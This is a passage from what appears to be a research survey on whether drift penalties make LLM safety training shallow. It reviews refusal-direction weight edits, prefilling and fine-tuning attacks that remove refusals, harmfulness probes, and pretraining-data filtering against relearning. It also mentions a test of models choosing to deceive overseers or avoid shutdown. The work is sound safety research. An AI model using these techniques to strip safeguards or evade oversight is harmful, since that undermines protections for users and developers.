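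Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, measured only how often models gave harmful answers, using 1,418 prompts from five datasets. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, and rose by 25 points after supervised fine-tuning. The supervised models were two outside releases trained on different data, so the comparison was not controlled.

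The average for reinforcement learning also combines very different starting points. Two of the six models began from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had no assistant training and gave harmful answers to 63% of prompts in the largest dataset. Those two became less harmful, and they account for the entire fall in the average. For the three models that started as assistants, the results on the individual datasets work out to a rise of about 2 points, which is a small loss of safety but still far less than 25 points.

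Cho and colleagues also explain when reinforcement learning should leave safety alone. If training reaches the ideal solution of the penalised objective, the change in safety on a given prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w]}, \qquad w = e^{g/\beta},$$

where *s* is the probability that a given kind of answer is safe, *g* is the probability that it earns the reward, and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. Safety changes only if safe answers to that prompt earn more or less reward than unsafe ones. A program that checks arithmetic gives no reward to any answer to a harmful request, so the ideal solution leaves the refusal as it was.

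The result treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) shows how much this can matter. The experiment used GRPO to teach two versions of a model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. Only one version had seen safety material in the last part of its pretraining. Both reached around 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 6.1 points in the version with safety pretraining and by 16.9 points in the other.

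One plausible reason the loss is not usually larger is that GRPO can only reinforce behaviour the model already produces fairly consistently (*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, 2026). A model that nearly always refuses rarely writes a harmful answer, so training has few opportunities to reward one. This protection depends on the training environment as well as the model. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine largely kept their refusals, but behaved less safely than the original assistants once they began to search. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found toxic output on 31.4% of benign prompts after GRPO-style reasoning training, compared with 17.7% for the ordinary assistant, though supervised training had a worse effect.

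### Starting from an untuned base model

None of this evidence shows that a model kept close to an untuned base model is safe, and neither Shenfeld and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues claim that it is. The results from experiments that start with base models suggest that it is not. In Cho and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 26% of the prompts in the largest dataset before reinforcement learning on mathematics and 28% afterwards.

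In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the released checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B from each stage of training. They gave each checkpoint a standard set of harmful requests and had another language model judge the final answers.

| OLMo 3 7B checkpoint | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model, general tasks | 55.7% |
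| Same, mathematics | 35.1% |
| Same, code | 25.7% |
| Same, mixed tasks | 20.2% |
| Same, instruction following | 10.3% |
| Assistant after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% |
| Assistant after all stages | 3.9% |

Latif and colleagues did not measure drift, and the checkpoints differ in their training data, so the table cannot show that closeness to the base model caused the high rates. It does show that on-policy training from a base model does not reliably produce refusals. Supervised fine-tuning, which causes the most forgetting in the other experiments, had already brought the rate down to 3.0%. Teaching a base model to refuse means making it stop doing something it used to do, so a method that preserves existing behaviour well has no particular advantage.

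When the goal of training is safety, a penalty on drift trades some of that safety for capability. In *Safety Instincts* (2025), a model trained with a weak penalty resisted 99.7% of attacks, but its score on a reasoning benchmark fell by 5.6 points. With a penalty a hundred times stronger, it resisted only 93.6%. On-policy methods can ease the trade-off. Erichson and Dong (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained reasoning models on their own answers, using a copy of the same model, prompted to be safe, as the teacher. The models kept more of their reasoning ability than when they were trained on fixed answers. The updates were concentrated on early tokens, where the model either complies or refuses. Qi and colleagues found that safety training had made most of its changes there too.

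## The view that distance from the base model is the wrong thing to measure

The first two views both treat distance from a reference model as informative, one as a warning sign and the other as a good sign. A third view holds that total drift is of little use for judging safety. The arguments for it are that the measured drift depends on the text researchers use, that a model's internal state can register harm without changing what the model writes, and that the behaviour an attacker recovers may not come from pretraining.

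### One model, two distances

A KL divergence between two language models is an average over some set of prompts and answers, and different sets can give very different results. The forgetting law uses prompts from the task a model has just learned, while Qi and colleagues measured per-token divergence on harmful answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and that training moves a model by 50 nats on those prompts and by 0.01 nats on all others. The average drift is about 0.015 nats, compared with 0.010 if training had not changed the model on harmful prompts.

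A large change in safety doesn't require a large divergence either. The invented model from the first section raised its refusal rate from 30% to 99% with only 1.14 nats of drift, whereas one of the small models Chen and colleagues trained drifted 39 nats while learning to answer general-knowledge questions.

So the first two views do not contradict each other. Preserving abilities calls for staying close to the base model on ordinary prompts, while deep safety calls for moving away from it along harmful answers. One model can do both in principle, but this is difficult in practice because the same parameters produce both kinds of answer.

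In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can separate them. They started from two assistants, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their objective pushed each model's internal state towards refusal, both when it read a harmful prompt and when it was partway through a harmful answer. The most heavily weighted term was a KL penalty that kept the model close to the original assistant, but only on answers to harmless prompts. The table compares the results with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data and, for Qwen, with RepBend, an earlier method that alters internal states more broadly.

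| Model | Mean success of four attacks | Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | Mean score on five ability benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original assistant | 43.0% | 10.9% | 66.8 |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 64.7 |
| Llama, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 67.0 |
| Qwen, original assistant | 63.2% | 9.1% | 71.4 |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 63.0 |
| Qwen, RepBend | 1.9% | 100.0% | 46.2 |
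| Qwen, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 71.7 |

HARC greatly changed behaviour under attack without changing the ability scores. It differs from supervised fine-tuning in both its penalty and its treatment of internal states, so the penalty alone may not explain the gap between them. But the result shows that a developer can change a model substantially on harmful prompts while keeping it stable on ordinary ones.

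Testing a model on a narrow choice of inputs can be misleading. RepBend refused all the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are written to resemble harmful requests, but its general-knowledge score was within 0.1 points of the original assistant's and its mathematics score within 1.2. Anyone who tested only those two abilities would have concluded that training had barely changed the model.

A change that keeps a model close to its base on ordinary prompts may still be easier to reverse. An attacker with access to the weights could undo HARC with roughly 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues suggest that their change is easier to reverse than a broader one because it is narrow, which also protects the model's abilities. If they are right, the two goals do conflict, but in how well the model resists further training, not in how it behaves when first released.

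### Removing refusal with a narrow edit

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each layer for every token it reads or writes. The activations at the last layer determine the probabilities of the next token. KL divergence compares only those probabilities, so it does not measure anything inside the model that does not affect them on the text in question.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in the activations of 13 open-weight assistants with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activations on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, which gave them a direction in activation space. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers erased the activations' component along this direction, and refused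 harmless requests when they added the direction. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga could be dangerous.

They also made the erasure permanent by editing the weights. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the attack success rate for Qwen 7B rose from 7.0% to 79.2%. For Llama-2 7B, it rose from zero to 22.6% with the model's default system prompt, a standing instruction that includes safety guidelines. Without that prompt, it reached 79.9%.

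Ordinary abilities hardly changed. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on general knowledge, science questions and mathematics rose or fell by at most 1.5 points. Scores on a truthfulness test fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, possibly because some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to what the models had learned to refuse.

An edit that left ordinary performance almost intact removed most refusals, which is strong evidence against using drift on ordinary text to measure safety. It is not evidence against measuring divergence on harmful prompts, where the edited and original models clearly differ.

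Later work has complicated the idea of a single direction. Arditi and colleagues had called their own result an existence proof and said that the direction's meaning was unclear. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Wollschläger and colleagues in 2025, found families of directions that can each control refusal, according to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and admissions that a task is beyond the model. The directions differed, but steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports from experiments on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B that a written chain of thought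 disrupts simple steering in reasoning models. The single direction is therefore better understood as an effective way to control refusal than as a full account of it, and the argument about drift requires only that it can control refusal.

### Harm that registers without a refusal

The direction that controls refusal may not be the one that represents harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it and mark the start of the assistant's turn. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

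When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for harmful requests it refused. Its activations at the end of the formatting tokens that followed resembled those for harmless requests. Activations at the first position mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, and those at the second mainly reflected whether the model would refuse it.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this reading. They followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless instructions, pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which itself resembles a refusal. The two pushes would have had the same effect if the directions represented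 the same thing.

Fine-tuning on 50 to 400 harmful examples made the models accept new harmful requests but barely changed the harmfulness signal at the end of the request. Some attacks do suppress this signal. Rewriting a request in persuasive language sometimes made the activations look harmless, and a detector built on the signal caught only 42% to 75% of the successful persuasion attacks, depending on the model.

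These measurements concern the prompt, but whether the signal survives once the model has begun a harmful answer matters more to the dispute over shallow safety. *Any-Depth Alignment*, which Zhang and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, offers the strongest evidence that it does. Their method uses the formatting tokens that mark the start of an assistant's turn. Software inserts them into the unfinished answer at intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If the new tokens contain a refusal, the software ends the answer there. Otherwise it discards them and the original answer continues.

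Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token harmful prefill. Reinserting the marker raised the refusal rate above 95%, even after 500-token prefills. With Gemma-2-9B-it and 500-token prefills, refusal rose from at most 1.3% to between 79% and 94% on four sets of harmful requests. The method worked less well on models that already refused less reliably, such as a DeepSeek reasoning model. Reinserting the marker didn't change the weights, so any measure of how far training had moved the model from its base model would be the same with or without the marker, even though the model behaved safely with it and not without it.

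On a less generous reading, the model recovers because the marker puts it back at the start of a turn, where safety training has taught it to refuse, with a harmful request and half a harmful answer in its context. A shallowly aligned model should refuse there. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to repeated refusal training at that marker. The recovery shows that the model can still judge the text as harmful when prompted to start again, but not that it was making that judgment while it wrote.

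### What probes find after a compliant opening

Researchers look for the signal directly by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Shallow to Deep*, trained one on Llama-2-7B-Chat to separate 100 harmful requests from 100 harmless ones. The probe was over 98% accurate at the end of the request. When they forced the model to begin its answer with a short compliant phrase, accuracy fell to about 50%, or chance. They concluded that the representation of harmful intent decays as the model writes.

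Zhang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion using probes on many models, including the same Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the choice of model cannot explain the disagreement. However, the measurements differed in other ways.

| | Any-Depth Alignment | From Shallow to Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Token read | Inserted assistant marker | Current token of the answer |
| Layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat | 15, near the middle | Last |
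| Activations used to train the probe | At markers inserted throughout answers | At the end of the request |
| Accuracy during an answer | Over 99.5% | About 50% |

How well a probe works depends heavily on which token it reads, and the two studies agree on this more than their conclusions suggest. When Zhang and colleagues read the newest token of the answer instead of an inserted marker, their own probes did consistently worse, and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct harmful and harmless answers became harder to tell apart as the answer grew longer. In a separate analysis of one harmful answer from Gemma 2, internal features linked to refusal were almost inactive during the answer and became active at the inserted marker.

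The way the probe was trained could account for much of the remaining gap. A classifier fitted at the end of a request learns how harm is represented in the activations there. If the same information is represented differently later on, the classifier will fail even though the information is still present. The second half of *From Shallow to Deep* suggests that something like this happens. Zhou, Song and colleagues trained another probe, a small neural network, on the frozen model's activations after compliant openings and partway through harmful answers. They then used its output as a penalty when training the model to return to refusal, and the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 27.1% to zero. The probe could hardly have guided that training if a compliant opening had erased the information.

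Results from Chua and colleagues also support the view that the signal persists. They extracted a harmfulness direction from the first 32 tokens of answers and examined three kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One attack rewrote harmful requests so that the prompt did not register as harmful, but the signal returned strongly during the answer. Another disguised the request as a programming task, and the signal stayed weak throughout. They plotted each attack at the token where its signal was strongest, so the results show that the signal appears at some point in the answer, but not that it lasts.

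*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reported very accurate probes on the first tokens of prefilled answers. It should not count as evidence because, according to a November 2026 correction, errors in the evaluation code left its experimental results unsupported.

Probes in general may also detect something that merely accompanies harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* trained its probe on harmful answers from a single GPT model that the researchers had stripped of its safeguards, and on harmless answers from other sources, so the probe could partly have learned that model's style. But the probe also worked on harmful answers that other models wrote under attack, cutting the attacks' success rate on Gemma-2-9B-it from over 50% to 2%. It raised few false alarms on harmless tasks.

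On balance, the evidence supports the claim that information about harm remains available partway through many harmful answers. It gives weaker support to the claim that the model recognises the harm as it writes, because a probe can use information that the model's output does not reflect. A direct test would train a new probe at each token position and layer of one model, and compare each with a probe carried over from the end of the request.

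### Pretrained behaviour or learned helpfulness

Post-training teaches a model to answer questions directly and completely, as well as to refuse some requests. If an assistant complies with a request it would normally decline once its refusal is bypassed, that compliance may come from post-training rather than from the base model. The argument that safety training is shallow depends on the assumption that getting past a refusal exposes the base model.

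The weight edit by Arditi and colleagues, for example, removes the refusal direction and leaves the rest of post-training in place. In their preliminary tests, the model's chat behaviour changed little apart from refusal. The edited model answers harmful requests as an assistant would, rather than continuing the text as a base model would.

Base models also refuse some harmful requests. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat models refused 90%. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, refusal depended on the same direction in the model's activations before and after chat training. Adding the chat model's direction to the base model produced more refusals, and erasing it nearly eliminated them. In these two models, post-training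 seems to have strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already created.

That mechanism may have come from other chatbots. Both models were released after ChatGPT, whose refusals had by then spread across the web, and their developers may have filtered the pretraining text or added synthetic examples. LLaMA 1 7B, trained on text from before ChatGPT, also refused about half of the requests, but often bluntly or by claiming not to understand. Erasing the direction did not stop its refusals. Kissane and colleagues identified refusals by their wording, so the answers not counted as refusals were not necessarily harmful, and some were probably incoherent.

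How often a base model refuses also depends heavily on the prompt. In a follow-up test posted in the discussion beneath the study by Kissane and colleagues, the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain template. It refused all of them when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, though in some of these refusals it only claimed to be unable to help. The base model therefore has no single behaviour that an attack on an assistant could restore.

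To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare three models with the same pretraining: the base model, the aligned model, and a "helpful-only" model that had the same post-training without the refusals. They would give all three the same harmful requests and the same compliant openings, then score how often the answers were harmful and how specific and useful they were. If the aligned model's answers were no more useful than the base model's, pretraining would be enough to explain them. If the aligned model's answers matched the helpful-only model's and were clearly better than the base model's, post-training would have supplied much of what the attacker gained. The base model would need a few harmless example dialogues in its prompt so that it did not score badly just for failing to recognise the format.

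Existing studies cover parts of this comparison. Kissane and colleagues compared base and chat models but had no helpful-only model. Arditi and colleagues edited models to be close to helpful-only, but the attack comparison did not include the corresponding base models. Latif and colleagues tested OLMo 3 checkpoints, including several trained from the base model on tasks unrelated to safety. Reinforcement learning on general tasks made unsafe answers more common than in the base model, while training on instruction following made them much less common.

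Harmful answers most likely draw on both pretraining, which supplies the facts, and post-training, which supplies the readiness to set them out clearly. If so, moving an assistant further from its base model would not necessarily make it safer, because training it to be more helpful would also increase the distance and could make it better at completing a harmful answer that an attacker had started.

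## The view that the base model itself must change

The views so far start from an existing base model and differ on how far post-training should move it, or on whether the distance matters. A fourth view is that developers should change the base model itself. If post-training has to stay close to the base model to preserve its abilities, it makes sense to make the base model safe first.

Small drift is dangerous only if the base model can and will complete a harmful answer. If the base model lacked the necessary facts, an attacker who got past the opening refusal would learn little. If it tended to stop partway through harmful text, the post-trained model would do the same even at positions that post-training had left unchanged. The KL penalty would then help preserve safety as well as ability.

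Post-training is also poor at removing what a model has already learned. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) states that "alignment is not unlearning". *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo existing techniques for erasing knowledge after pretraining.

### Knowledge and disposition

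A safer base model could differ from an ordinary one in its knowledge of facts and procedures, such as which mutations help a virus to spread, or in its dispositions, such as a tendency to comply with harmful requests or refuse them. A model can have dangerous knowledge but refuse to share it, or be willing to help with a harmful request but not know enough to do so.

Scientific knowledge and harmful tendencies, such as toxicity and willingness to comply, probably call for different changes to the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, so deleting those documents can keep a model from learning it. They suggest that harmful tendencies require no precise facts, and that a model may need to have seen harmful behaviour to avoid it. This would explain why filtering had worked for biology but not for harmful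 text in general. When they tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on filtered data, these did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each and varied how the training data was filtered. The filtering targeted biology knowledge that overlaps with weapons research but is fairly harmless in itself.

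The full filter had two stages. First, a language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the target subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining text, passed without further checks. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those it classified as containing the target knowledge. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in the final stage.

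The filtered models did about as well as chance on biology questions when the researchers scored each possible answer separately, without showing them the list of options. The models showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the kind of text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not raise the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful material.

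This protection is modest in absolute terms. Three hundred million tokens is about 0.06% of the amount used to pretrain the models, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than compute. Their biology text came from a collection of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make.

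*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) re-tests the same models and casts doubt on the reason for their resistance. Two sets of weights can produce identical outputs and still learn at different speeds. The researchers altered the strictly filtered model's weights without changing its outputs, then trained it on biology questions. After 293 updates it answered 69.3% of the training questions correctly, compared with 58.5% without the alteration and 68.9% for the unfiltered model. A similar alteration made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

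Rosati and colleagues go too far in concluding that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own, though their results do show that a slow attack doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. The runs were short, with three repetitions each, and on questions outside the training set the altered model still scored lower than the unfiltered one, at 54.0% against 60.0%. Multiple-choice accuracy can also rise without any gain in knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the full version of their biology test, so they used subsets designed to remove such shortcuts.

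Developers may be able to do more than delete dangerous text from the training data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, once every 50 steps of pretraining, they added a suppression step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. To measure resistance to relearning, they counted how many tokens of medical papers a model had to train on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about one billion parameters, a model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens. Adding a standard unlearning method after pretraining raised this to 0.15 million, while the suppression steps during pretraining raised it to 2.09 million.

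The figure of 0.10 million tokens for filtering alone doesn't necessarily conflict with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two experiments used different standards. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, and a small unfiltered model is not a demanding target. Answering specific questions depends more on facts, which a filtered model probably learns well after it has picked up the vocabulary and style.

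### Giving the base model safer dispositions

Maini and colleagues tried to change what a model learns from harmful text. They scored web documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite the mildly and moderately harmful ones with context and warnings. They turned the worst material into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and then into educational articles about the ethics involved. They also inserted a warning token throughout harmful passages so that, at each step of generating an answer, software could discard the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that token.

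The models in the experiment had 1.7 billion parameters, and all of them received ordinary safety training after pretraining. They then looked equally safe, with attack success rates near zero. Differences appeared after fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics problems.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% |
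| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Warning tokens added | 8.4% |

Deleting harmful text made the model slightly less safe, while each kind of added text made it safer. This fits the distinction between knowledge and disposition, since the tests measured whether models complied with harmful requests, not how expert their answers were.

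In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) added safety checks to the pretraining text. They split each document into segments of up to about 100 words and had a small safety classifier judge each one. After each segment they inserted a short "safety reflection" that labels the preceding text as safe or unsafe and gives the type of harm. An end marker follows each unsafe label, so a model that has learned the pattern stops writing when it detects harm. The model learns to write these checks itself, whereas *Any-Depth Alignment* relied on software to insert its markers.

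Li and colleagues trained their main model, which had 1.7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. They also trained versions with 135 million, 360 million and 4 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of pretraining, they compared these with models trained on safety reflections only in post-training. At every size, the models trained on reflections in both stages were harder to break with prefilling and optimised prompts. The 1.7-billion-parameter model caught 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% for its post-training-only counterpart, though it also raised slightly more false alarms. Both withstood fine-tuning on harmless examples. Fine-tuning on harmful examples soon removed reflections learned only in post-training, while those learned in both stages lasted longer.

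This protection depended heavily on who controlled the model. The fine-tuning tests assumed a company that mixes about 30 of its own training examples into each customer's data and makes every answer begin with a reflection. Without those two measures, the attack success rate was 20.8% instead of 0% after harmless fine-tuning, and 79.5% instead of 7.0% after harmful fine-tuning. So safety reflection may suit a hosted model, but it offers little protection for an open-weight one.

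Disposition also covers how a model behaves when nobody asks it for anything harmful. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, gave 6.9-billion-parameter models questions with two options, one of which had an AI system misbehave, for example by deceiving its overseers or avoiding being shut down. A base model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad option 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text lowered this to 31%, and adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the total, lowered it to 9%. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the one with the added documents. The added documents lowered average scores across seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points. Choosing between two written options is very different from acting, but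 the experiment shows that a tendency acquired in pretraining can survive post-training.

### Objections to changing the pretraining data

A model can use a fact it has not memorised if the prompt supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, their filtered models did well on the biology questions. Circuit breaking prevented this, so they recommend combining it with filtering. But no combination they tested withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the information. They argue that a person who can find the right passage for the model could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This argument is less convincing for a capable model that can search widely and combine what it finds. They also think the weakness could be useful in hosted models, because a company could train a model without dangerous knowledge and give only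 trusted customers access to a database that supplies it.

Harmful and useful knowledge also overlap. Li and colleagues showed how much this can matter using a very small model and a made-up world of drugs and their effects. They counted text as harmful only if it started from an injury and named a drug that would cause it. When they deleted all such text, the model could still work out the answers from statements about side effects, and prefilling drew out harmful answers 30.6% of the time. Deleting every mention of injuries brought that rate close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Safety reflection held the rate to 7.6% with no loss of accuracy.

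More precise filtering can reduce the overlap without eliminating it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. For the same loss of medical ability, their models kept more ability in biology than models trained on document-filtered data. Multiple-choice scores in medicine fell to around chance on two of three tests, while scores in biology fell slightly and scores in other subjects did not fall. This is a good result, but medicine and biology are easier to tell apart than, say, defensive and offensive uses of the same laboratory technique.

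Another worry is that a model which has never seen harmful text will not recognise harm. The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% when Maini and colleagues used only the safest text supports this. When developers filter out knowledge, the result depends on how they do it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model whose training data had medical words removed refused new medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model whose data had whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

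They think the first model succeeded because it only had to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. It was worse than an unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach it to refuse questions about one but answer those about the other. The remedy for disposition is to show the model harmful material in a form that marks it as harmful. Timing may matter too. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found that models often kept their safety best through harmless fine-tuning when such material was introduced 20% to 60% of the way through pretraining. Starting earlier made safe and harmful text easier to separate in the model's activations.

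### Whether the results hold for larger models

Most of these models are tiny by current standards, and training a large one from scratch several times is too expensive for most researchers. For knowledge, the available trends favour the view. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering worked better as the models grew. The largest model with medical words removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the advantage of suppression over filtering rose from threefold at 113 million parameters to twentyfold at one billion. A more capable model might still be better at inferring a missing fact from the remaining text, and a trend among small models cannot rule that out.

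The evidence on disposition is mixed. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person moral reflections into about 10% of pretraining documents, including every document a classifier rated harmful. In their largest model, which had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, inserting the reflections from the start instead of only in the final stage of pretraining improved choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas by 19 points, compared with about 4 points in a smaller model. For resisting jailbreaks, adding them only in the final stage worked at least as well. Developers who mainly want robust refusals may therefore not need to repeat all of pretraining.

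The largest test is much less encouraging. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, continued pretraining existing base models, the largest with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about an AI that dispatches trading ships and follows a charter of fair rules, even at the expense of profit. They then fine-tuned the largest model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, although the model's answers in conversation still expressed a preference for following the rules.

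The task was fictional and involved no harmful requests, and the model learned the new disposition late in training, from 190 million tokens of documents. A disposition learned throughout pretraining might last longer. But the result is direct evidence that what a model learns before post-training doesn't always survive a little contrary fine-tuning.

### What the view predicts for prefilling and fine-tuning

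If pretraining has removed the relevant knowledge, prefilling should produce an answer that is compliant but wrong. The medical answers that Rathi and Radford collected from filtered models were often fluent but false. A judge that scores only compliance would count such answers as successful attacks, so a fair test has to check whether the content is correct. If pretraining has changed the model's disposition instead, the model should stop or return to refusing partway through, even where its next-token probabilities are close to those of its base model. Safety reflection passed this test, but Li and colleagues found that prefilling easily broke Maini and colleagues' released model, which relied mostly on rewritten text.

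The view predicts that fine-tuning a filtered model on a handful of harmful examples will make it willing to help with harmful requests but will not restore the knowledge filtered out of its training data. Recovering that knowledge should require data that contains it, and more data when more knowledge is missing. Fine-tuning on harmless data should not restore any of it. The view would be hard to defend if filtered models regained accurate, detailed answers as quickly as unfiltered models stop refusing.

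A model with a safer disposition should also stay safe after harmless fine-tuning, because the behaviour it falls back on is safe. Deliberately harmful fine-tuning should need more examples to work than it does on an ordinary aligned model. So far, the first prediction has held up better than the second. No change of disposition tested here has given lasting protection against an attacker who has the weights and can train on harmful examples.

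## Does the penalty on drift cause shallow safety?

The evidence mostly suggests that the penalty on drift does not cause shallow safety, though it plausibly could. The penalty applies to every change in a model's output, and changing the first few tokens is enough to turn a harmful answer into a refusal, so training could keep the penalty small by leaving the rest alone. But ordinary safety training gives a model almost no reason to change what it does after a harmful opening, and the penalty for such a change would be close to zero.

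### Where training pushes

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives the fullest mathematical account of where in an answer safety training acts. Young assumes a score *H*(*y*), from 0 to 1, for how harmful a complete answer *y* is, and studies training that minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[H(y)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}\big).$$

This is the standard penalised objective with harm as a negative reward and the base model as the reference. The weight λ equals 1/β, so a larger λ means a weaker penalty on drift.

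Suppose a base model refuses a harmful request at the start with probability 0.3. Otherwise it begins to comply, then abandons the answer with probability 0.05 or finishes it with probability 0.95. For now, only a finished answer counts as harmful.

Young first defines *h*ₜ as the expected harm of an answer if the model continues from its first *t* tokens. In the example, expected harm starts at 0.665. It falls to zero if the model refuses and rises to 0.95 if the model begins a harmful answer. Each token changes the expected harm, and the harm of the complete answer is the starting value plus all these changes. The refusal-prefix experiment by Qi, Panda and colleagues in effect roughly measured *h*ₜ in base models. Most of the fall in harmful answers came with the first two words of the refusal.

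Training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers expected harm fastest. Young splits the gradient, which determines that direction, into one term for each position:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[H(y)] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

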